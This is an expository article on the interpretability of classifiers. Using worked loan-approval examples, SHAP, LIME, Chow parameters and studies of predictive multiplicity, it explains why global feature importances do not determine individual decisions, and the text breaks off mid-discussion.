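# Global and local understanding of a classifier: why knowing which features matter does not tell you what it will decide

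## What it means to understand a classifier as a whole and in a single case

A classifier is a function, usually learned from data, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort medical scans into healthy and diseased or loan applications into approved and rejected. People who build or audit classifiers can understand them in two ways. Global understanding is knowledge of how the classifier behaves across its inputs. Local understanding is knowledge of what it outputs for a given input and what would change that output. Global understanding often doesn't provide local understanding, though it is natural to expect that it would.

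A feature is a property of the input that a classifier can use. Suppose a lender's classifier uses three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a steady income, low debt, and a long credit history. An analyst has studied the classifier and correctly found that income matters most. A woman then applies who has a steady income, high debt, and a short credit history. Her income counts in her favour and the other two features count against her. The analyst cannot tell whether the classifier will approve her, because knowing that income matters most is not enough to determine whether it outweighs the other two features together.

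The example is small but close to practice. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes how the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. The features include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of applicant, which can be pictured as the corners of a cube. Each edge joins two applicants who differ in a single feature. The classifier labels every corner "approved" or "rejected". The decision boundary is the border in the space of inputs where the output changes from one class to another. On the cube, it cuts every edge that joins an approved corner to a rejected one. (If the lender entered income in dollars, the boundary would run somewhere between two salaries.) Local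 understanding of the woman's case starts with knowing the label at her corner and which of its three edges the boundary cuts.

The ground truth is the correct class of an input, whatever the classifier outputs. Here it depends on whether the applicant would repay the loan. A model error is an input on which the output differs from the ground truth, such as a rejected applicant who would have repaid. The boundary is a property of the classifier, so a person can know a great deal about borrowers while knowing very little about the boundary.

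### The full rule and a summary of it

The full rule of the loan classifier is a list of eight outputs, one for each corner. Anyone who has the list can look up the output for the woman's corner. The analyst has only a ranking of three features, which contains less information. Each of the eight corners can carry either label, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, but there are only 13 ways to rank three features, including ties. Many rules must therefore share a ranking, even though any two of them give different labels to at least one applicant.

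Most of the 256 rules are unrealistic, since no sensible lender would hold a steady income against an applicant. If a "yes" never counts against the applicant, 20 rules remain. Even these 20 include two that rank income as the most important feature but reach different decisions, one approving the woman and the other rejecting her.

The full rule therefore determines every output, which the ranking may not do, but a person can use the rule to predict outputs only if they can work through it. Lipton calls this property simulatability, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He concluded that no type of model is automatically simulatable. A very deep decision tree (a flow chart of questions that ends in a class) may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

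The effort can also differ from one input to the next. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) shows a tree in which one input reaches its answer at a depth of 5, after 17 elementary operations, and another at a depth of 10, after 32. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can still inspect the whole model and calculate an output. With eight applicants, the loan rule is far below any such limit. With thirty yes/no features, there would be about a billion kinds of applicant, and an analyst who wanted to know the whole classifier would need a compact rule or have to settle for a summary.

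### How analysts obtain importance scores

The usual summary of a classifier is a list of feature importances, which are numbers that measure how much each feature affects the outputs, either on average (global) or for one input (local). Feature importances are one kind of post-hoc explanation, an account of a classifier's behaviour computed after training.

The simplest global score for a feature comes from shuffling its values. For example, an analyst randomly shuffles the income column in a table of applicants, runs the classifier on the altered table, and counts the outputs that change. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, studied a similar count. For each entry in the dataset, they replace a feature's value with each alternative for which the dataset has a matching entry, and count how often the classification changes. They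 proved that, up to a constant factor, this is the only measure that meets three conditions: renaming features or their values doesn't change the scores, a feature that never affects the outcome scores zero, and scores add up in a particular way when separate sets of observations are combined.

On the cube, their count depends only on how many of the four income edges the boundary cuts. "Income matters most" then means that the boundary cuts more income edges than debt edges or history edges. The count doesn't show which income edges are cut, and the woman's case depends on that. Datta and colleagues also note that, with yes/no features and every combination present, their measure coincides with the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power. That index likewise doesn't show which votes the most powerful member of a committee will lose.

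Standard permutation importance also shuffles a column, but compares accuracy instead of counting changed outputs. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, describes scoring the model on the data, shuffling one column, scoring the model again, repeating the shuffling and scoring, and comparing the scores. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) expresses the comparison as a ratio, the model's expected loss with the feature shuffled divided by its expected loss without shuffling. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the expected loss, and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference.

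An importance score based on accuracy requires the true labels, while a count of changed outputs does not, and the two measures can disagree. Suppose that shuffling the debt column reverses 100 outputs, of which 50 go from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Accuracy does not change, so debt gets an importance of zero, although 100 applicants received a different decision.

A feature that is important to one accurate model may be unimportant to another, so Fisher and colleagues computed the range of a feature's importance across all the well-performing models in a given class. Models that are about equally accurate can also disagree on individual inputs, which is called predictive multiplicity. So knowing what matters in lending can't replace examining this particular classifier.

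Some importance measures also have a plainer defect. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) found that popular measures for models built from many decision trees can lower a feature's score when the model changes to depend on that feature more. But this defect doesn't explain the analyst's trouble with the woman's application, because the ranking in that example is right.

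Local scores are computed for one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model near that input. LIME generates variants of the input, for example by deleting words from a text, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model with only a few features, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The chosen model *g* minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* measures how badly *g* approximates the classifier *f* in the neighbourhood π, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. The weights in *g* are the local importances. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that features that are important globally may not be important locally, and vice versa.

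*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which takes the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output, and divides it among the applicant's features. The average output is the best guess about an applicant when nothing is known about them. SHAP reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. In most models, the size of each change depends on which features were revealed earlier, so SHAP averages the changes over all possible orders. The average output plus the sum of the feature scores exactly equals the output for that applicant.

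Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive scores has this summing property, gives zero to absent features, and never lowers a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only after someone has defined the model's value when some features are missing, and that this choice has its own consequences. Additive methods also differ in their starting value. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions both the average output and the output for a chosen baseline, such as an empty text.

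Analysts can compute a feature's global score by averaging its local scores. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula for a feature's local score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If a lender's scoring formula adds 40 points for a steady income and 70 per cent of applicants have one, an applicant with a steady income gets an attribution of 40 × (1 − 0.7) = 12 points, and an applicant without one gets 40 × (0 − 0.7) = −28. These attributions average to zero across all applicants, so analysts average their absolute values instead, which gives 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 28 = 16.8. This is a reasonable measure of how much income moves scores in general, but no applicant has an attribution of that size.

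Averaging discards information about individual cases, and an analyst can preserve some of it by keeping the local explanations. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a whole model using the local SHAP explanations of every sample in a dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues show the user a small selection of inputs with their explanations, chosen to cover the important features without repetition. With either method, the user still has to guess what the classifier will decide for a new applicant who resembles none of the explained ones.

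For images, the usual local explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Lipton cautions that such a map applies to only one input, and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

### Two meanings of "global"

Two papers from 2016 contain most of the distinction between global and local understanding. Lipton separated models that a person can grasp whole from post-hoc explanations, which include local explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues, in the LIME paper, separated trust in a single prediction from trust in a model. A year later, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined both kinds of interpretability explicitly. Global interpretability means knowing what patterns are present in general, such as the key features that govern the formation of galaxies. Local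 interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected global knowledge to be useful for science or for detecting bias, and local knowledge for justifying a decision.

The loan analyst has global understanding by that definition but not by the one in Slack and colleagues, where "global" means understanding the entire trained model with all its decision paths. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also requires global understanding to cover each single case. Its example is a set of differential equations for the spread of an epidemic, and it adds that a complex deep model usually can't be explained in this way. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) puts both ideas under one heading, which covers how a model makes its predictions and which of its parts influence them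 most.

The meaning of "global" can shift even within a single paper. When Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, they mean an explanation that matches the classifier everywhere. A few pages later, the "global understanding" they offer consists of a handful of explained examples. Global understanding in the broad sense includes both the full rule and a summary of it, so whether it lets a person understand a single case depends on which of the two they have.

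### Prediction as a test of understanding

An experimenter can avoid this vocabulary by asking a person to predict the classifier's output for a new input, a task called forward simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed it among possible experiments on explanations and specified that the person must match the model's output "regardless of the true output". The experimenter could show the analyst the ranking and the woman's application, ask for the classifier's decision, and score the answer to measure the gap between global and local understanding.

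In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after a stated change to the input. For example, if the classifier has rejected the woman, the person might predict whether it would approve her if she paid off her debts. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version asked what must change to reach a desired output, though they allowed for variants. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used the version in which the experimenter supplies the change. Slack and colleagues describe a practical use for both tasks. A defence attorney whose client has received a computed risk score may want to check that the score is right, and then argue about how much small changes in the client's details would change it.

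A person can score well on counterfactual simulation without understanding the classifier by always answering "no change", which is right whenever the change to the input does not alter the classification. To prevent this, Slack and colleagues chose their inputs so that the classification changed in half of the pairs.

Forward simulation can also be too easy because people bring their own knowledge. Researchers therefore measure the gain from an explanation against a baseline. In the protocol of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor answers once without the explanation and once with it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) likewise defines simulatability as the degree to which explanations help a simulator predict a model's outputs. Without a baseline, researchers could not tell whether a loan officer used the explanation or just assumed that the classifier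 would turn the woman down because the officer would. Assuming that the classifier will decide as you would is called belief projection, and it gives correct answers as long as the officer and the classifier agree. The inputs that the classifier gets wrong are therefore the most informative ones to ask about.

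## Worked examples with the same important features and different decisions

Two classifiers with only three yes/no features can have identical feature importances but make different decisions about the woman with a steady income, high debt and a short credit history. The features are *a* (steady income), *b* (low debt) and *c* (long credit history), with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the woman is applicant 100. We assume that all eight combinations are equally likely.

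The lenient rule approves an applicant if *a* or (*b* and *c*), so the applicant needs either a steady income or both low debt and a long history. The strict rule approves an applicant if *a* and (*b* or *c*), so the applicant needs a steady income and at least one of the other two.

| Applicant (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | reject | reject |
| 001 | reject | reject |
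| 010 | reject | reject |
| 011 | **approve** | **reject** |
| 100 (the woman) | **approve** | **reject** |
| 101 | approve | approve |
| 110 | approve | approve |
| 111 | approve | approve |

The importance of income can be measured by comparing the four pairs of applicants who differ only in income. Under either rule, income changes the output in three of the four pairs. The exception under the lenient rule is 011 and 111, who are both approved, and the exception under the strict rule is 000 and 100, who are both rejected. Low debt and a long history each change the output in one pair out of four under either rule. Under both rules, changing a feature from "no" to "yes" can turn a rejection into an approval, but never an approval into a rejection.

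| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping income changes the output | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Flipping debt changes the output | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Flipping history changes the output | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average absolute SHAP value of income | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Average absolute SHAP value of debt | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Average absolute SHAP value of history | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The analyst can learn a lot from the importances. Of the 20 rules in which a "yes" never counts against an applicant, only three make income strictly the most important feature, and one of those uses only income. An analyst who knows that all three features matter can therefore narrow the options to the lenient rule and the strict rule, and predict six of the eight decisions with certainty. The analyst can only guess the decisions for the woman and applicant 011, and more precise importance scores wouldn't help because the two rules have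 the same ones.

The SHAP values in the table agree because the two rules are mirror images. The strict rule rejects anyone who lacks a steady income, and anyone who has neither low debt nor a long history. Swapping yes with no in every application, and approval with rejection in every decision, turns it into the lenient rule. Each SHAP value under the strict rule is therefore minus the value that the opposite applicant gets under the lenient rule. The table averages absolute values, which removes the minus signs, and the eight applicants include everyone's opposite, so the averages are the same for both rules. The same symmetry exists in voting theory, where *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) notes that each voter has the same power under a yes/no voting rule as under its mirror image, on both the Banzhaf and the Shapley–Shubik index.

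The woman's own SHAP values differ between the two rules, but averaging across applicants removes the difference. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the lenient rule has an average output of 5/8. Her income adds 11/24, and her debt and history subtract 1/24 each, so the total is 1 and she is approved. The strict rule has an average output of 3/8. Her income adds 5/24, and her debt and history subtract 7/24 each, so the total is 0 and she is rejected.

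### Two rules that disagree about everyone

Two classifiers can even have the same feature importances and give opposite outputs on every input. Suppose a bank uses two features, whether an application form gives a local address and whether a bank statement does. One classifier flags the application if the documents conflict, with exactly one giving a local address, and the other flags it if they agree.

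Changing either feature always changes the output, so both features have the highest possible importance under both rules. Each feature also has the same average absolute SHAP value, 1/4, under both rules. An analyst who knows these scores exactly, and knows that the classifier is one of these two rules, still has no better than an even chance of predicting any output.

### Why the scores leave the decision open

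The loan rules differ only in their threshold. Both give an applicant two points for a steady income, one for low debt and one for a long history. The lenient rule approves anyone with at least two points, and the strict rule requires at least three. The woman and applicant 011, who has low debt and a long history but no steady income, each have exactly two points, so the lenient rule approves them and the strict rule rejects them. A threshold of one or four would make all three features equally important, so the importance scores narrow the threshold to two or three, but they are the same for both.

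Feature importance also doesn't determine decisions when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of the others. Debt has an importance of 1/4 under both loan rules, but low debt helps different applicants. Under the lenient rule, it helps only those with a long history and no steady income. Under the strict rule, it helps only those with a steady income and a short history. The cut-off creates this interaction in the loan rules, since the points simply add up, but no choice of points and cut-off can reproduce the either/or rule.

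Applicants are hard to predict when their features conflict. If a "yes" never hurts an applicant and the rule does not give everyone the same decision, it always approves applicant 111 and rejects applicant 000, whatever the importances are. For both disputed applicants, income favors one decision and the other two features favor the opposite one.

The feature that matters most on average can have no effect on a particular decision. The figure of 3/4 for income is an average over four pairs of applicants, and the woman belongs to only one of them. Under the lenient rule, losing her income would change her decision, but paying off her debts would not. Under the strict rule, she is rejected with or without her income, and paying off her debts would get her approved.

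When features are correlated, SHAP can give them the same importance under two rules that decide new cases differently. Suppose that half of a lender's past applicants had both a steady income and low debt, and the other half had neither. One rule uses only income and another uses only debt, and they agree about every past applicant. SHAP needs a rule's expected output when only some of an applicant's features are known, and one way to get it is to average over past applicants who share those features. Knowing either feature then reveals the other, so income and debt each get an average absolute SHAP value of 1/4 under both rules. The woman, with a steady income and high debt, matches no past applicant, and the two rules decide her case differently. The flipping test would distinguish the rules, but only by trying combinations of features that no past applicant had.

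### Whether a richer summary would be enough

The analyst could reply that a better summary than a list of importances would predict the decision in the woman's case. This is true for the loan rules. The lenient rule approves 5/8 of applicants and the strict rule approves 3/8, so the importances and the approval rate together identify the rule.

This works for all linear threshold functions, which are rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. Suppose each feature and each output is coded as +1 or −1, and all combinations of the *n* features are equally likely. The Chow parameters of a rule *f* are then *n* + 1 numbers: the average output E[*f*(*x*)], and for each feature the average product E[*f*(*x*)*x*ᵢ], which is large when the output tends to match the feature. They are 1/4, 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 for the lenient rule, and −1/4, 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 for the strict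 rule. A theorem that C.-K. Chow published in 1961 states that if *f* is a linear threshold function, no other yes/no rule of any kind has the same Chow parameters. *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (De, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2012) gives a short proof.

The lenient rule shows how the proof works. If we set its cut-off at 1.5 points, each applicant's margin is their points minus 1.5. The woman's margin is 0.5 and applicant 000's is −1.5. We then multiply each applicant's margin by the rule's output, +1 or −1, and add up the eight products. Under the lenient rule, the output always has the same sign as the margin, so every product is positive and the total is 9. A rule that decides any applicant differently makes at least one product negative and gets a lower total. The strict rule, for example, gets 7.

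The margin is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the Chow parameters are enough to calculate this total without knowing any individual decision. A rule with the same Chow parameters as the lenient rule therefore also has a total of 9, and it can only reach 9 by making the same eight decisions.

A ranking gives the order of the features but omits the sizes of the average products and the average output, which the theorem requires. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (2020) studies how to recover a threshold rule when only some of the Chow parameters are known. The loan rules show that a single missing number can leave the rule undetermined.

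The theorem also requires exact values. De and colleagues proved that if another rule's Chow parameters are close to those of a threshold rule, the two rules disagree on only a small share of inputs. But this share can shrink very slowly as the distance ε between the two sets of parameters decreases, and no bound of the form ε^*c* holds for any fixed positive *c*. A reconstructed rule that matches the original on 99 per cent of applicants may still decide the woman's case differently.

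Predicting a decision from the parameters also requires turning them into a rule. Chow's proof shows that the parameters belong to only one rule but gives no method for finding it. De and colleagues describe an exact method whose running time grows exponentially with the number of features, and a faster one that produces an approximation. So a person could have a mathematically complete summary and still be unable to use it to predict a decision.

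For rules that aren't threshold functions, the Chow parameters may be nearly useless. For example, they are all zero for both the either/or rule and its reverse. An analyst could add more numbers, such as the average product of the output with each pair or triple of features. *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions* (2026) finds that determining a random yes/no rule this way typically takes almost half of all the possible coefficients. With thirty features, half would be about 500 million numbers. This is a pessimistic case, because learned classifiers have far more structure than random rules. Still, a richer summary is enough only if the analyst knows what kind of rule it summarises.

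### Models that let a reader compute each output

Some models are simple enough that a person can know the full rule. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) lists decision trees, point systems and generalized additive models as models people can interpret by examining their internals. The loan rules are point systems, so anyone who knows the points and the cut-off can work out that the woman has two points and needs two or three, depending on the rule.

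A short rule list works the same way. The strict rule becomes "if the applicant has no steady income, reject; otherwise, if debt is low, approve; otherwise, if the history is long, approve; otherwise, reject." The woman has a steady income, so she passes the first line, but she has neither low debt nor a long history, so the last line rejects her. The list also shows that either low debt or a long history would have been enough for approval.

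A generalized additive model replaces the points with one curve per feature. Suppose the income curve gives +1.2 at the woman's salary, the debt curve gives −0.9 at her level of debt, the history curve gives −0.4, and the model approves totals above zero. Her total is −0.1, so the model rejects her. The curves and the cut-off are the full rule, so a reader can also look along the debt curve for the level at which she would be approved. If the lender published only the average height of each curve, the reader would again have only a list of importances and could not compute her total.

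### Accurate models that disagree about individuals

The examples so far are small and invented. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how often accurate models trained on real data disagree about the same person. They used eight datasets from studies of American defendants and prisoners, with outcomes such as rearrest or failure to appear in court. For each dataset, they searched for the linear classifier with the fewest training errors, then for other linear classifiers whose error rate was at most slightly higher.

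Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competing model replaced the baseline model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends both measures to risk scores, illustrates ambiguity with a system that declines to predict for anyone to whom some competing model gives a different prediction. In that system, ambiguity would be the share of people left without a prediction.

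Marx and colleagues compared a baseline model with competing models that had at most one percentage point more error. On a rearrest dataset from the journalists' investigation of the COMPAS risk score, 44 per cent of people received a different prediction from at least one competing model (ambiguity), and switching to a single competing model could change up to 17 per cent of predictions (discrepancy). Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. On a dataset about violent rearrest, 72.9 per cent of African-Americans received conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2 per cent of white people.

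All of these models are weighted sums, so anyone with the weights can calculate each output. Knowing only that a model is linear and accurate is much less useful than knowing its weights. In one comparison, two models had the same error rates, 32.7 per cent in training and 33.4 per cent on new data, but made different predictions for one person. Being 25 or younger added 0.5 to the score in the baseline model and 10.3 in the other.

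Marx and colleagues show that a model's accuracy doesn't determine its decisions. Their two models also weight features differently, so the evidence that feature importances don't determine decisions either comes from the loan rules.

Marx and colleagues also use the either/or pattern. They place 25 points at each corner of a square and label a point positive if exactly one of its two features is true. A linear classifier can get at most three corners right. Four classifiers do this, each wrong about a different corner, so all four are 75 per cent accurate. Any two of them disagree on half of the points, so discrepancy is 50 per cent. On every point, one of the four disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100 per cent.

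When two classifiers give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed the two models' total errors. This gives the paper's bound on discrepancy, 2*R* + ε, where *R* is the baseline model's error rate and ε is the most by which a competing model's error rate may exceed it. When both are small, the models can disagree about only a small share of people. Knowing the true outcome for a disputed person still doesn't reveal what an unexamined model will output, because only some of the accurate models get that person right.

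Researchers call the set of nearly equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every model in the set is generally intractable. A common alternative is to train many models and keep the accurate ones, but this can miss much of the disagreement between models. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models to the COMPAS data with a standard package, they found an ambiguity of 10 per cent and a discrepancy of 7 per cent, far below the figures from their full search. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), which applies the idea to the European Union's AI law, recommends varying both the training data and the model's settings or random seeds. It finds that both kinds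 of variation are needed to capture the relevant conflicts.

Ambiguity counts a person as disputed even if only one competing model disagrees, but *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that some people receive different predictions across many of the models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions varied most near decision boundaries, and the woman is near the boundary under both loan rules. The paper proposes correcting the models so that they disagree less, which makes them somewhat less accurate. Even if all the models agreed, a person would still have to examine one of them to learn what they predicted, though one would be enough.

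### What averaging hides in trained models

Many developers learn about a model from an average of its local scores. Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers who had used interpretability tools, and all ten used rankings based on the mean absolute local score somewhere in their work. The researchers then examined how much such a ranking leaves out.

One model used American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain, the profit from selling assets, ranked third by mean absolute SHAP value, but it was among the three most influential features for only 20 per cent of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean, 0.43 compared with 0.73, but were in the top three for 34 per cent. Capital gain has a very large effect on a minority of people, which can produce the same mean as a moderate effect on everyone.

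The ranking changes with the statistic used. Capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by range (the difference between a feature's highest and lowest local scores) because a few people had extremely large losses. The researchers also used a "typical range", from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which excludes the most extreme cases. In a model of mortality risk, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. This suggests that the red cell count mattered greatly for a few unusual patients.

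In a second interview, seven of the developers described a model after seeing the usual ranking, and again after seeing four rankings based on different statistics. Most first described the model in terms of a few top features, then became less certain when they saw the other rankings. One said that the extra plots had "broadened my confidence intervals" about each feature's importance. The sample was tiny, everyone saw the material in the same order, and nobody had to predict an output. But the plots shown with the usual ranking already contained the full distribution of the scores, and the developers were still overconfident.

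The method of combining local scores can also determine whether a ranking describes the model at all. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) tests several methods on LIME's word scores. The original LIME formula adds up a word's absolute scores across all texts and takes the square root. Common words such as "the" can rank highly under this formula because they occur in so many texts, even if their effect in each one is small.

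To test a ranking, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each text in order of global importance and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They did this for a classifier of positive and negative sentences and for one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 subjects. Deleting words in the order given by the LIME formula did only slightly better than deleting them at random. Averaging a word's scores over the texts that contain it did better, as did reducing the importance of words whose scores were spread across many classes. The better rankings identify words that tend to matter, but the deletion test doesn't measure whether a reader could use those words to name the class of a new text.

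### From one explanation to a general claim

A reader may also generalise from a few local explanations without computing an average. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) tested such generalisations on a neural network that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence that the network correctly classified as positive, "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48 and "for" had −0.02. A reader might conclude that the network gives very positive words a large positive weight and ignores function words.

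Zhou and colleagues turned each conclusion into a rule that predicted a range of scores. The rule for positive words predicted that any word more positive than "memorable" would score at least as high as "memorable" did. It was right for 3.1 per cent of the words it covered. To make it right 90 per cent of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which excludes little except clearly negative scores. The rule for function words predicted scores between −0.05 and 0.05 and was right 64 per cent of the time.

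A rule is judged by three measures. Coverage is the share of words to which the rule applies, and validity is how often the actual score falls within the predicted range. Sharpness measures how narrow the range is, based on how often a random word's score would fall outside it. Sharpness is necessary because validity is easy to achieve with a range so wide that the reader learns almost nothing from it.

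Reading more explanations helped less than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues simulated analysts who drew rules from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. With ten explanations, only a rule about function words had a validity above 80 per cent. Separate rules for each word did best overall, but thirty explanations produced more than 500 of them, often with very different ranges for similar words. The researchers then spent about three hours writing nine general rules using 300 sentences. On new sentences, these rules covered every word and were right 89.4 per cent of the time, but their ranges were so wide that a random word's score would have fallen within them about 74 per cent of the time.

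These rules predict SHAP values, which a reader would still have to add up to get the network's output. Under the nine rules, an average function word can score anywhere from −0.07 to 0.12, so ten of them could together contribute anything from −0.7 to 1.2, compared with 0.48 for "memorable". Zhou and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty may be that word-level scores can't represent how words work in combination.

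## Proofs about what explanations can reveal

Anyone who has the exact SHAP values for an input can add them to the model's average output to get its output for that input. But they may still not know what would change that output, which local understanding also requires. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently flexible models, using SHAP values to infer what would change the output can be no better than random guessing.

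### Attributions and the effect of changing a feature

The theorem covers every attribution method (a method that gives each feature of an input a score) that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for an input *x* add up to the model's output for *x* minus its average output over a baseline, which is a chosen distribution of comparison inputs:

φ₁ + … + φₚ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].

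A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on a single feature, their number of open credit accounts, and approves anyone who scores at least 55. Applicants have from one to five accounts, each number is equally common, and the applicant in this example has three.

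| Open accounts | 1 | 2 | 3 (the applicant) | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under model A | 10 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Score under model B | 10 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is 50 − 40 = +10 under both models. Both models reject the applicant. Model A would approve her if she opened a fourth account, and model B would approve her if she closed one. She cannot tell from the attribution which change to make, and if she takes +10 to mean that more accounts would help, she is wrong under model B.

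Models can also behave identically near the applicant but give her different attributions. If the lender raises model A's score for five accounts from 40 to 90, the average rises to 50 and her attribution falls to zero. Scores for applicants with two, three or four accounts haven't changed, so an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values close to zero that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

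The proof uses the same trick, starting with a choice of any behaviour near the input, such as rising or falling, and any attribution. It fixes that behaviour within a small interval around the input and attaches a straight line outside it. The line's slope controls the model's average output, so some slope produces the chosen attribution. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features, because the one-feature function can be a separate term in a sum.

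This requires some of the baseline to lie outside the interval, since otherwise the model's outputs there would not affect the average. The class of possible models must also contain functions with such bends. Large enough neural networks with the common ReLU units meet this condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function, but linear models don't.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all models that fit the hypothesis. They prove that for any test based only on the attribution, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, so the test does no better than tossing a coin without looking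 at the attribution.

The theorem is about using a score for one case to answer a question about that same case, not about moving between global and local understanding. But the problem arises from the model's global behavior, since the attribution depends on an average that includes distant inputs. A global importance score doesn't help either. The attributions for one to five accounts are −30, 0, 10, 20 and 0 under model A, and −30, 20, 10, 0 and 0 under model B. An analyst who saw all five could tell the models apart, but the mean absolute attribution is 12 for both.

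A worst-case theorem does not show how common such failures are, so Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a result about averages. They considered the curves *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, and a suitable baseline. At *x* = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied individual features by up to 10 per cent of their range. They checked whether the attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the input) sometimes did much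 better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The researchers suspect this is because the models trained on tables were simpler.

The poor results on the direction of change may be partly due to how the experiment used the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues treated a high attribution as a reason to raise the feature, which can fail even for a linear model. For example, an applicant without a steady income gets a negative attribution for income, although gaining one would help her. They chose this reading because it is consistent with published applications. The theorem is stronger because it covers every way of reading the scores.

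Their remedy is to run the model on altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, enough random trials near the input will detect a feature's effect with any desired probability. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect such an effect over 90 per cent of the time. By the same formula, five evaluations would be enough for a single pixel. For the applicant with three accounts, the auditor needs only two evaluations, one with the number of accounts changed to two and one with it changed to four.

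### What one explanation reveals about the rest of the classifier

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies what an explanation of one decision can tell a person about how the classifier treats other cases. It starts with the set *F* of all functions that the person considers possible. Learning the output for one input narrows *F* to the functions that give that output, and learning the explanation narrows it further to those for which the explanation is also correct.

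Suppose the woman with a steady income, high debt and a short history knows only that a "yes" never counts against an applicant, which leaves 20 possible rules. The lender approves her, as six of those rules would. These six approve everyone with a steady income and differ only on the four kinds of applicant without one. The lender then explains that it would have rejected her if she had no steady income. This excludes only the rule that approves everyone, leaving five.

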